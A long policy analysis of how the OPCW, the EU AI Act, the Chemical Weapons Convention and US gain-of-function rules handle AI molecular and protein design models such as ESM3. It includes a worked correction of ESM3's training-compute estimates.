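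The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against them, asked 15 experts to study AI during 2025. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agrees with the central point of the 2022 commentary, stating that models that screen medicines for toxicity "can, in principle, be repurposed" to identify harmful chemicals. It also concludes that AI could reduce the expertise and time needed to design toxic chemicals, and that people with limited chemistry training could increasingly use such tools to pick candidates "for further consideration".

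This is a more worried assessment than Blum's, but the two are compatible because a list of candidates for further consideration is still far from a weapon. The experts recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI, list warning signs of misuse, and talk to the companies that sell relevant software. They also recommended that it explore predictive tools of its own to prepare for chemicals nobody has used yet. A blanket ban on models that can recognise new poisons would therefore deny inspectors those tools too.

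### What the case means for risk tiers

The company built its model to find medicines and ran the exercise to warn people about weapons, so a regulator who asked about its purpose would have received an honest and reassuring answer both times. The model's distance from patients also stayed the same when its results changed from possible medicines to possible nerve agents, so a use-based system would have put it in the same tier before and after.

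The hazard-based controls of the time would not have done much better, because such controls can only catch hazards that someone has thought of. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sam Weiss Evans writes that US oversight had concentrated on pathogens and on knowledge that could be directly misapplied, and had overlooked other dangers, including those from combining AI with biology. Evans argues that new threats are most likely to appear in the areas of science that get the least security attention.

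An invitation to a conference in Switzerland prompted Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to examine how its technology could be misused. The organisers had chosen speakers by what their research could do, a hazard-based criterion, but they had no power to make anyone attend or to restrict a model afterwards. Evans objects to relying on this kind of luck and wants companies to be alerted to possible misuse at the start of the design process. Avin described one inexpensive way to do this. A British programme for AI start-ups that he advises asks every company in its first weeks how people might misuse its technology and what it would do about it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could have answered the same questions long before the invitation.

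Evans says all research is dual use, which may be a good attitude for scientists but is too broad a basis for a rule. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones (2026) agrees that the concept of dual use should shift attention from what researchers intend to how they manage risk. But he warns against using it to accuse scientists or to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis, and he wants stronger oversight only where the risks are greater. For drug-design models, this would mean applying stronger oversight to the few with worrying abilities, rather than to all the models used by the many hundreds of companies that use AI in drug discovery.

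Assigning tiers by hazard would require someone to test the models, and the obvious test is close to what Urbina and Ekins did. They felt uneasy about having done it once, and pointed out that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to create them again. A government that required the test from every developer would create many lists of possible poisons, held by companies with varying standards of security. So a hazard-based rule would need to specify who may run such tests, who sees the results and what happens to the results afterwards.

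### What one exercise cannot establish

The experiment provides almost no evidence about the likelihood of harm. Its evidence about hazard is incomplete because nobody has tested the new molecules. It had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the model added to what skilled chemists could already do. Kovac noted that good chemists had been designing new molecules for a long time. The people who ran the experiment were also experts using their own software, so their success is weak evidence of what a layperson could achieve.

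Early alarm about a technology can turn out to be excessive. Brackmann and colleagues recall that people at the same conference series once worried that 3D printing would let weapon-makers get around export controls, and that by 2022 the technology had not developed in the way they feared. The 2022 experiment produced no weapon, but that isn't reassuring, because the researchers never tried to make one. A single test of one company's model also can't show the limits of what later models can do.

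Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's demand for a practical demonstration is difficult to meet, because the most direct way to find out whether the new molecules are dangerous would be to make some, and responsible researchers won't do that just to settle an argument about regulation. Researchers can learn something about the likelihood of harm in safer ways. In 2024, both OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published studies of whether language models could help people carry out a biological attack. When Blum wrote his chapter for SIPRI, he knew of no public study that had set out to assess the risk from AI and chemical weapons.

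## The EU AI Act: tiers by use, a research exemption and a category for systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers far more than medicine, so it could in principle deal with the misuse that medicines regulators leave out. It takes both approaches to risk, with some rules that rank AI systems by use and others that put extra duties on the developers of very capable general-purpose models, partly because such models could help someone make a weapon. Most molecular design models probably fall under neither set of rules.

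The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which is the working product built around a model. A chatbot, for example, is a system that contains a language model.

### Ranking systems by use

Under Article 6, an AI system can count as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an independent assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover products such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices. A system can also count as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III. Drug discovery is not among the Annex III areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy.

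The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, largely decides which purpose counts. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the European Commission tried to limit abuse of this in draft guidance in May 2026. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude the high-risk uses. But this rule only affects providers who are vague about uses on the high-risk lists.

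The duties for high-risk systems also mostly concern error. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes them as addressing bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency. A generator that designed poisons accurately and predictably could do well on most of these. The amendments also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers said this was because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up national authorities.

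### A drug-discovery generator under the Act

Suppose a drug company in Belgium trains a model to propose molecules and uses it only in its own laboratories. Article 2(6), as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The model seems to qualify for as long as the company uses it for nothing else. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

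The position is less clear if a software firm sells the same generator to drug companies. Article 2(8) no longer applies, because the generator is on the market. Article 2(6) might apply, since the customers use the generator only for research, but the Act doesn't explain whether something made for sale can have research as its sole purpose. EFPIA, the drug companies' federation, reads the exemption as covering any AI system used solely for medicines research and development. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, reads it more narrowly, as covering only models developed solely for scientific research and not for commercial applications. The wording of Article 2(6) doesn't mention commerce, which favours EFPIA's reading, but "sole purpose" is a strict test for a product that customers can use as they like. Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reports that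 stakeholders have asked the Commission to clarify the exemption, particularly for preclinical research and the development of medical products.

The answer makes little difference to the generator's tier. EFPIA's fallback argument is that most AI for medicines research falls under none of the product laws in Annex I and none of the uses in Annex III, and so cannot legally be high-risk. This looks right for both a molecule generator and a toxicity predictor. The amended Act defines a safety function as preventing or mitigating risks to health, which fairly describes a toxicity predictor's purpose, but the predictor would still have to be part of a product on the Annex I list, and medicines are not on it.

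The result could change if a company sold software that designed or chose a treatment for an individual patient, because that software might be a medical device. EFPIA accepts that most medical devices with AI will be high-risk. The Act's ranking by use is therefore close to the European Medicines Agency's.

The generator would not move to a higher tier if a customer used it to look for poisons, because the tier depends on the provider's intended purpose. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but doesn't use it to set the tier. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so even a generator that an army had built to design weapons would not count as high-risk, though other laws deal with the weapons.

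### A ban that depends on capability

EU lawmakers wrote a different kind of rule in the July 2026 amendments. From 2 December 2026, the amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break this ban without intending such output. It does so if the system's design, training or capabilities make the output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it.

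This is a hazard-based control in a law that mostly ranks systems by use. It also takes account of how providers distribute their systems. In their explanation, the lawmakers suggest that a provider who keeps control of a system, for instance by running it through a website, could follow up and report misuse. For open-source releases, they say corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system.

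A similar rule for molecules would be harder to write, because nobody can confirm that a predicted poison is poisonous without making it, whereas a moderator can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it. Still, the ban makes it hard to argue that EU product law can consider only what a provider intends.

### The case for exempting research

EFPIA argues for the exemption on the grounds that the Act should support innovation and the freedom of science and not undermine research. It adds that companies can already discuss their use of AI with medicines regulators, for instance by asking for scientific advice, and that these regulators can judge a specific use in its full context. On this view, a second regulator would mainly add paperwork, since companies will also keep following strict rules for clinical trials and monitoring side effects whether or not the Act applies to them.

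There are good reasons for the research exemption. Most research models never leave the laboratory, and scientists change them too often for a formal assessment to stay accurate for long. Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University who wants the Act to cover powerful biological models, also supports leaving room for academic work. The European Commission made a similar judgement in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It dropped several smaller models from its reference examples because academic groups and other non-commercial developers had trained them purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

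The weakness of EFPIA's argument is that the existing oversight addresses errors rather than misuse. An official advising a company on a clinical trial has no reason to ask who else could use the company's molecule generator. This may not matter much if the company keeps the generator secret. It matters more when a laboratory publishes a model, because people may download it for purposes other than research, even if research was the laboratory's purpose.

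The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to those who put them on the market. It defines making a model available on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so the duties may not apply to a university that posts a model online outside any commercial activity. Because universities often share their work with industrial partners, it is hard to tell when their publication of a model counts as commercial.

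### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, whatever product someone builds with it. Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. Its developer must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

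Article 55 places heavier duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety and security. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the possibility that AI will make weapons easier to develop.

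The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply, also treats these weapons as a central concern. Hopkins points out that it covers models that could make biological attacks more common and models that could make an attack more devastating. She associates language models mainly with making attacks more common, because they can give more people knowledge and practical advice. She thinks some biological AI tools, which are models trained mainly on biological data, could have either effect.

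According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category in several ways:

- Evaluations may show that it has high-impact capabilities.
- The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations (individual calculations).
- The Commission may designate it, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII.

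Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of the input and output types to consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. This is the closest the Act comes to a hazard-based control on tools that design proteins or genomes, since the Commission could act on what a model can do before anyone misuses it. But the Commission can only designate general-purpose models.

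The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay them. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The Commission's test for generality

The Act doesn't specify how to measure generality, so the Commission proposed a test in its July 2025 guidelines. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

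The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. It chose compute because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. It included language as a type of output because language models can communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it wrote that no other type "confers such a wide range of capabilities".

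A model that passes the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. The guidelines also say that a model can "exceptionally" be general-purpose despite failing the test, if it has significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so few developers are likely to ignore them.

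### Where ESM3 falls

ESM3 is a biological AI tool from EvolutionaryScale that handles a protein's sequence, shape and function together. A scientist supplies part of this information and the model predicts the rest, which lets people design proteins not found in nature. Anyone can download the smallest of the three versions, but the two larger ones are available only through the company's online service, which has safety filters.

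Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3 with the Act's criteria, first asking whether the systemic-risk duties ought to apply to it. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that the model could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and not validated by measurements. Other researchers doubt that such tools would help an attacker much. Most of the legal analysis does not depend on the ratings.

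ESM3 clearly meets one part of the definition of a general-purpose model, since other developers can build it into many kinds of software. Whether it is general enough is harder to judge. Recital 98 suggests that a model is general if it has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on a large amount of data without people labelling each example. Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. However, Recital 99 gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as typical cases, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of something broader. ESM3 can predict shapes, label functions and design sequences, but only for proteins.

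Under the Commission's guidelines, ESM3 probably falls outside the definition because it does not write in any human language. The guidelines also exclude models trained specifically for chess, weather patterns or "physical systems" if they can do only a narrow set of tasks, however much compute went into them. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They report that Moulange, Nelson and Wünn reached a similar conclusion about specialist biological models in January 2025, before the Commission published its guidelines.

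Hopkins agrees that there is a gap but thinks the Commission could close it by clarifying its guidelines. She suggests, among other things, treating protein and DNA sequences as a kind of language. The guidelines offer some support for this, since they never specify human language and computer code is counted as text in a footnote. But it is still a stretch, because people don't communicate in protein sequences, and communication is one of the Commission's reasons for singling out language.

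She also suggests using the exception for models that fail the normal test but are still general. She argues that ESM3 stores a great deal of biological knowledge and works across sequence, structure and function, and that narrow biological tools become more flexible when people combine them. The exception is the better route, though the Commission would have to decide that a wide range of tasks within one science is enough to make a model general. The argument about combinations is weaker, since nearly any program becomes more versatile when someone connects it to others.

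### Which ESM3 passed the compute threshold

Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold by a factor of ten. This appears to be a mistake. They give its training compute as 1.07×10^24 operations and cite the paper by Hayes and colleagues that introduced ESM3. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or unit of data. For 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that Qureshi and colleagues mention, this gives:

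6 × (1.4×10^9) × (7.71×10^11) ≈ 6.5×10^21

That is about one-fifteenth of the Commission's threshold. To reach 1.07×10^24 operations, the small model would have needed about 165 passes through all the data, while the largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed only a little more than two.

Other evidence suggests that the figure describes the largest model. Hopkins gives 10^24 operations for "ESM3-large". PPC Land reports that the Commission's reference models, which have between 0.6 and 3.8 billion parameters, took at most 6.5×10^23 operations to train, so if the figure described the small ESM3, that model would have used more compute than any of them. The table applies the rule of thumb to each version, assuming one pass through the data.

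| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Estimated operations | Above 10^23? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | 6.5×10^21 | No | Free to download |
| Medium | 7 billion | 3.2×10^22 | No | Online service |
| Large | 98 billion | 4.5×10^23 | Yes | Online service |

These estimates are rough, since EvolutionaryScale may have trained the versions for different lengths of time. But the estimate for the small model would have to be off by a factor of 15 for the model to cross the threshold.

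The correction widens the gap, because the open version of ESM3 fails both parts of the Commission's test, not just the language part. If the Commission accepted protein sequences as a language and changed nothing else, the test would cover the largest version, which already has safety filters, but not the open version, which anyone can copy.

A compute threshold is a defensible way to choose models because larger models are usually more capable. A 2023 US order, since revoked, also set one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues expect the larger versions of ESM3 to do better on harder tasks, but they also write that the core functions are the same in all three sizes. Compute also does not reflect who can get hold of a model.

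### Ways to close the gap

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly enough to treat ESM3 as general-purpose and then designate it as a systemic risk.
- It could revise its guidelines, either by dropping or relaxing the language requirement or by recognising models that perform many tasks within one field.
- Lawmakers could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it was general-purpose.
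- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed European Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term option and would also like the Commission to revise the guidelines. Designation has no minimum level of compute, so it could in principle apply to the open version. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it isn't obvious how to compare a protein designer with a chatbot. EvolutionaryScale could also contest the decision. Hopkins objects to designating models one at a time because the results may be inconsistent and models that nobody brings to the Commission's attention would stay unregulated. She would prefer general guidance on biological models.

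An amendment to the Act would address the problem most directly, but it would take years. It would let the Commission consider a model's hazard without first deciding whether the model is general, which has little to do with whether it is dangerous. Export controls could come sooner, but the current EU list doesn't include biological AI models, and adding them would do nothing about a malicious user inside the EU.

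According to press reports summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold for 2026 and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. Much of the pressure over the threshold comes from the growth of general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the 10^25 threshold and that experts and EU governments wanted the Commission to update it. Raising it would put biological AI tools even further below the level at which the law presumes a systemic risk. The largest ESM3 model is already at only about a tenth of the current threshold.

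Designating ESM3, revising the guidelines or making the proposed amendment would not remove the research exemption. Article 2(6) applies to models as well as systems, and the rules on systemic risk don't apply to a model that qualifies for it. Hopkins is confident that ESM3-large doesn't qualify, because it is a commercial product. But if selling software to drug companies can count as scientific research and development, EvolutionaryScale could make the same argument about a model that people use to study and design proteins. The Commission would then have to decide what ESM3 is for before it could consider the model's capabilities.

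## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban by purpose and controls by list

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and almost every country has joined it. Its test is hazard first and purpose second, unlike that of the EU's AI Act, which exempts research. A chemical that can kill or injure people counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose. The treaty also lists chemicals of particular concern so that inspectors know what to look for.

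### A definition that covers every poison

The OPCW's text of Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Such a chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

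Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, and water companies use it to disinfect drinking water, but under the purpose criterion it was a chemical weapon when the Syrian government dropped it on towns. The criterion would also cover a new poison proposed by an AI model as soon as someone made it to hurt people.

The convention's wording on types and quantities gives an inspector something to check besides the owner's stated purpose. A laboratory that says it is testing antidotes can justify a tiny amount of nerve agent, but not a tonne. The AI Act's "intended purpose" has no such check, and one is hard to devise for software, because a person planning a poisoning and a person looking for a medicine each need only one copy of the model.

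Governments can still disagree about purposes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments argued for years afterwards about whether law enforcement could justify using such chemicals. In 2021 the treaty's members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that law enforcement could not justify spraying them into the air. Russia voted against the decision.

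### The three schedules

The treaty's lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much use they have in civilian life.

| | Chemicals on the list | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Past weapons and close relatives, with little or no peaceful use | A limit of one tonne per country, for a few purposes such as medical research and protection; declarations and inspections |
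| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities | Declarations above thresholds between one kilogram and one tonne a year; inspections of larger sites |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that pose a risk but that industry makes in large commercial quantities | Declarations above 30 tonnes a year; inspections of some sites above 200 tonnes |

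A new member must make its first declarations within 30 days, according to *Information About the Convention* from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. Members must also declare factories that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most unlisted organic chemicals. The 200-tonne threshold reflects the treaty's original concern with armies that needed weapons by the tonne.

A chemical's schedule is therefore a poor guide to its hazard. Phosgene, one of the deadliest gases of the First World War, is on Schedule 3 because manufacturers use huge quantities of it to make plastics. Löfstedt's complaint that countries regulate chemicals most strictly when they can afford to ban them could apply here. But the lighter controls on phosgene are easier to defend, because the general purpose criterion still makes it illegal to use the gas as a weapon.

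### Why the treaty needs both parts

With the criterion alone, the OPCW would have little idea where to send its inspectors. Toxic chemicals are found in factories, farms, hospitals and garden sheds, and testing a sample can't show what someone intends to do with it. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of another member they suspect of cheating, but they have been very reluctant to do so. Routine inspections depend on declarations, so members have to agree in advance which chemicals and factories to report.

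If the convention relied only on its lists, any new chemical would be legal until governments agreed to add it. Members first changed the schedules in November 2019, when they added four entries for nerve agents, including Novichoks, to Schedule 1. The changes took effect in June 2020. *The Sarin shortcut* (Jogalekar, 2025) puts the delay between the first use of a Novichok and its listing at 27 months, apparently counting from the attack on Sergei Skripal in March 2018.

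That count is generous, because Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, revealed its existence to the press in 1992, about 27 years before the members acted. Some of the delay was probably deliberate, because a public list of nerve agents also tells would-be poisoners which chemicals work. But the OPCW's 2026 report on AI notes that there is still little public information about the newly listed agents, which makes it harder for the organisation to choose protective and detection equipment.

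The new entries were soon out of date. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that it resembled some of the newly listed agents but was not itself on the schedules. It was still a chemical weapon under the convention because it was used to poison someone.

Jogalekar wants the authorities to judge chemicals by their biological effects first and their structures second, and to keep "living lists" with the help of AI. This would bring the lists closer to what makes a chemical dangerous. But a customs officer can check a shipment's paperwork against a list of structures, whereas identifying an effect requires a laboratory test or a prediction. Some ordinary medicines and pesticides also act on the body in broadly the same way as nerve agents, so a list based on effects would need many exceptions. And if the OPCW kept adding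 predicted poisons to a published list, it would release the kind of information that the researchers in the 2022 experiment withheld.

Even the current lists are hard to use, because some entries cover whole families of chemicals and a supplier can't always look up a product by name. In a paper for the Stimson Center, Costanzi and Koblentz propose software that would check a chemical against the control lists automatically. This would make mistakes less common, but it would not update the lists.

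### Software and designs that nobody has made

Article II covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, munitions and devices designed to release them, and equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions. Molecular design models and files describing molecules fall into none of these categories. The treaty defines producing a chemical as forming it through a chemical reaction, so work done only on a computer does not count as production.

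It is harder to say whether someone can *develop* a chemical weapon on a computer. Article I bans developing chemical weapons as well as producing them, but the treaty does not define "develop". On a narrow reading, development starts when someone makes or tests something, because a weapon has to contain a toxic chemical and a predicted molecule doesn't exist yet. On a broad reading, the ban on development must cover work done before production, because otherwise it would add little to the ban on production.

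The broad reading is more convincing for a government weapons programme. If an army used a model to choose a new nerve agent that it planned to make, it would be odd to say the army had respected the treaty until the first batch was ready. Article I also bans military preparations to use chemical weapons, and helping anyone "in any way" to do what the treaty forbids. Members must make the same acts crimes under national law, so a person who knowingly designed a poison for an attacker could also be prosecuted. Neither reading would make it illegal to publish a general design model for honest reasons, and the 2022 experiment was almost certainly lawful, since its purpose was to warn people. No international court or OPCW decision appears to have settled where development begins.

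Lawyers have paid more attention to synthetic DNA and RNA. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues from the rules of treaty interpretation that these materials fall within the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep such weapons from non-state groups. It also recommends that governments make a statement on the subject under the Biological Weapons Convention, which suggests that the law could be clearer. Synthetic DNA is a physical material that can be shipped, but a speaker at a US National Academies workshop warned some years ago that people might be able to transfer information, such as a DNA sequence, without sending any material, which could make dual-use materials harder to control.

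### The OPCW's work on AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers first discussed AI at length in 2018, and in 2024 the organisation held a conference on it in Morocco with 190 participants. Its AI working group made 16 recommendations in the March 2026 report, but these are advice from scientists and don't bind governments. The Scientific Advisory Board, to which the group belonged, scheduled its next session for May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025).

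The OPCW report states that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The experts nevertheless think it could take an active role, for example by contributing to certification standards. They want it to keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for designing chemicals or planning how to make them, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check. They suggest these companies could verify users, block attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. All three are hazard-based controls, but the OPCW could only encourage companies to adopt them.

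Half of the recommendations are about the OPCW's own use of AI. The experts suggest using it to process members' declarations and spot inconsistencies in them, to identify unknown chemicals, and to train inspectors. Using AI on the declarations could help with an old weakness of the lists, which is that someone has to read and check a great many forms.

According to the experts, thousands of chemicals related to known warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current controls. They recommend that the OPCW explore using AI to map these chemicals and find the gaps in its inspection system. The results could help governments decide what to add to the schedules before an attack, rather than after one as they did in 2019. The results would also be very useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would have to guard them more carefully than most drug companies guard their models.

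The experts also worry that traditional warning signs will become less useful. Inspectors and police have tended to watch for people buying suspicious chemicals and equipment, but customers of a "cloud laboratory", an automated laboratory that carries out instructions sent over the internet, may never need to handle either. The report cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running such laboratories, and suggests that new warning signs could include unusual patterns in the requests sent to design software and attempts to hide who is sending them. Only the companies that run these services can see such patterns.

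### Who checks orders for custom chemicals?

Custom manufacturers make chemicals to a customer's design, and drug companies use them routinely. These manufacturers are well placed to catch misuse because they have to know what a molecule is to make it, whereas the developer of a design model may never find out what its users have designed. According to the 2022 commentary, custom manufacturing was poorly regulated.

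The treaty requires governments to ensure that people in their territory make and use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. For listed chemicals, governments do this through licences, reporting rules and limits on trade. Stimson Center's *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion* explains that Resolution 1540 also requires all UN members to control exports and shipments passing through their territory. Groups of countries have voluntary arrangements with further lists. Some export laws go beyond lists. An American company, for instance, needs a licence to export anything if it knows that the buyer will use it for chemical weapons, but this rule does not itself require the company to find out.

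No international rule appears to require custom manufacturers to screen every order and customer, and there seems to be no general equivalent of the duties US policy places on synthetic DNA suppliers. Some national laws may require more.

The OPCW has chosen to give advice. On 2 December 2026, Indian Chemical News' *OPCW launches KYC guidelines to prevent diversion of chemicals for illicit use* (2026) reported that the organisation had launched guidelines on "know your customer" checks, which help suppliers spot suspicious buyers before shipping. The OPCW's *Call for Nominations for the Review of the Indicative Guidelines* (2025) states that experts had worked on them since a meeting in Sri Lanka in 2024. The guidelines are "indicative", so companies can ignore them. Participants in an OPCW workshop on chemical security also grouped know-your-customer schemes with voluntary measures such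 as industry codes (OPCW, 2017).

Suppliers can also get standalone tools for this work. Sandia National Laboratories' *TESI© Software* (2024) describes the US laboratory's program for helping chemical sellers look for signs of a suspicious transaction. The program covers chemicals on the main international control lists and toxic industrial chemicals that could be dangerous if misused. These priorities make sense for a distributor whose products are well known. A custom manufacturer also gets orders for molecules with no history, so its staff may have little to assess except the customer.

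The OPCW's experts want the organisation to encourage technology providers, including cloud laboratories, to check their users, learn the relevant control lists and set up ways to identify suspicious requests. A manufacturer could go further and run each new molecule through a toxicity predictor, but the predictor would miss some poisons and flag many legitimate orders, since cancer drugs are often toxic by design. Drug companies would also want assurances that a screening service would keep their unpublished molecules secret. When an order was flagged, someone would still have to find out who the customer was and what they wanted the molecule for.

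## United States policy on dual-use and gain-of-function research

The US government has spent almost 15 years revising its rules on dangerous biological research. The early rules relied on a list of germs and toxins, much like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The latest version, from July 2026, covers every biological agent and depends on what an experiment could do to the agent. Both versions control experiments based on hazard, so the officials who wrote the latest one had to decide when a design on a computer becomes an experiment.

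United States policy covers two overlapping kinds of research. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to do serious harm. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, such as altering yeast so it produces a drug, and people mostly argue about the small share that could make a disease more dangerous.

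### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for the work, and the teams had sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

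In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions of two flu papers but omit details that could help someone repeat the work. Flu researchers voluntarily paused their experiments the next month. The pause lasted about a year, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, although six of its 18 voting members still opposed publishing one of them in full. Both papers came out within a few months.

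The board became involved too late to affect whether the experiments happened. The virus already existed and many people knew roughly how the teams had made it, so officials could only argue about publication. They have since tried to intervene before a funder pays for the work.

### From a list of germs to pandemic potential

The government's first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), issued in March 2012, used two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The other described seven experimental outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread. A project needed special oversight only if it involved an agent or toxin on the first list, was likely to produce an outcome on the second, and might yield results that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

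At first, federal agencies checked the projects they were funding. In September 2014 the government gave universities and other institutions duties too. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the new rules required scientists and their employers to do more to alert the government, but did not settle whether anyone should do certain kinds of studies at all.

The 15 agents included no coronaviruses, even though two had by then caused the deadly diseases SARS and MERS. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza, SARS and MERS.

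In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) replaced the pause with a review of each project likely to create or enhance a "potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that would probably spread widely among people and probably make them very ill or kill them. The test described properties instead of naming pathogens, so it could apply to a virus nobody had seen before.

Covid exposed a weakness in the second half of the test. It killed only a small fraction of the people it infected, but it infected so many that it caused a global catastrophe. The advisory board wanted reviews to cover more than just pathogens with a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). By January 2023, people were arguing over whether the board's proposals covered too many pathogens or too few (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023).

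In May 2024, the White House issued a new policy that merged the two systems. One category had a longer list of agents than before, and the other covered pathogens with pandemic potential. The rules covered more experiments than the old ones but were narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

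### Executive Order 14292

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed officials to revise or replace it. The order also called for new rules on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which the White House issued in November 2026.

The order introduced the term "dangerous gain-of-function research" and defined it as work that makes any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or easier to transmit. The work also had to be capable of significant consequences for society and involve at least one of seven outcomes. These were almost the same seven as in the 2012 policy, but the order in effect dropped that policy's list of agents.

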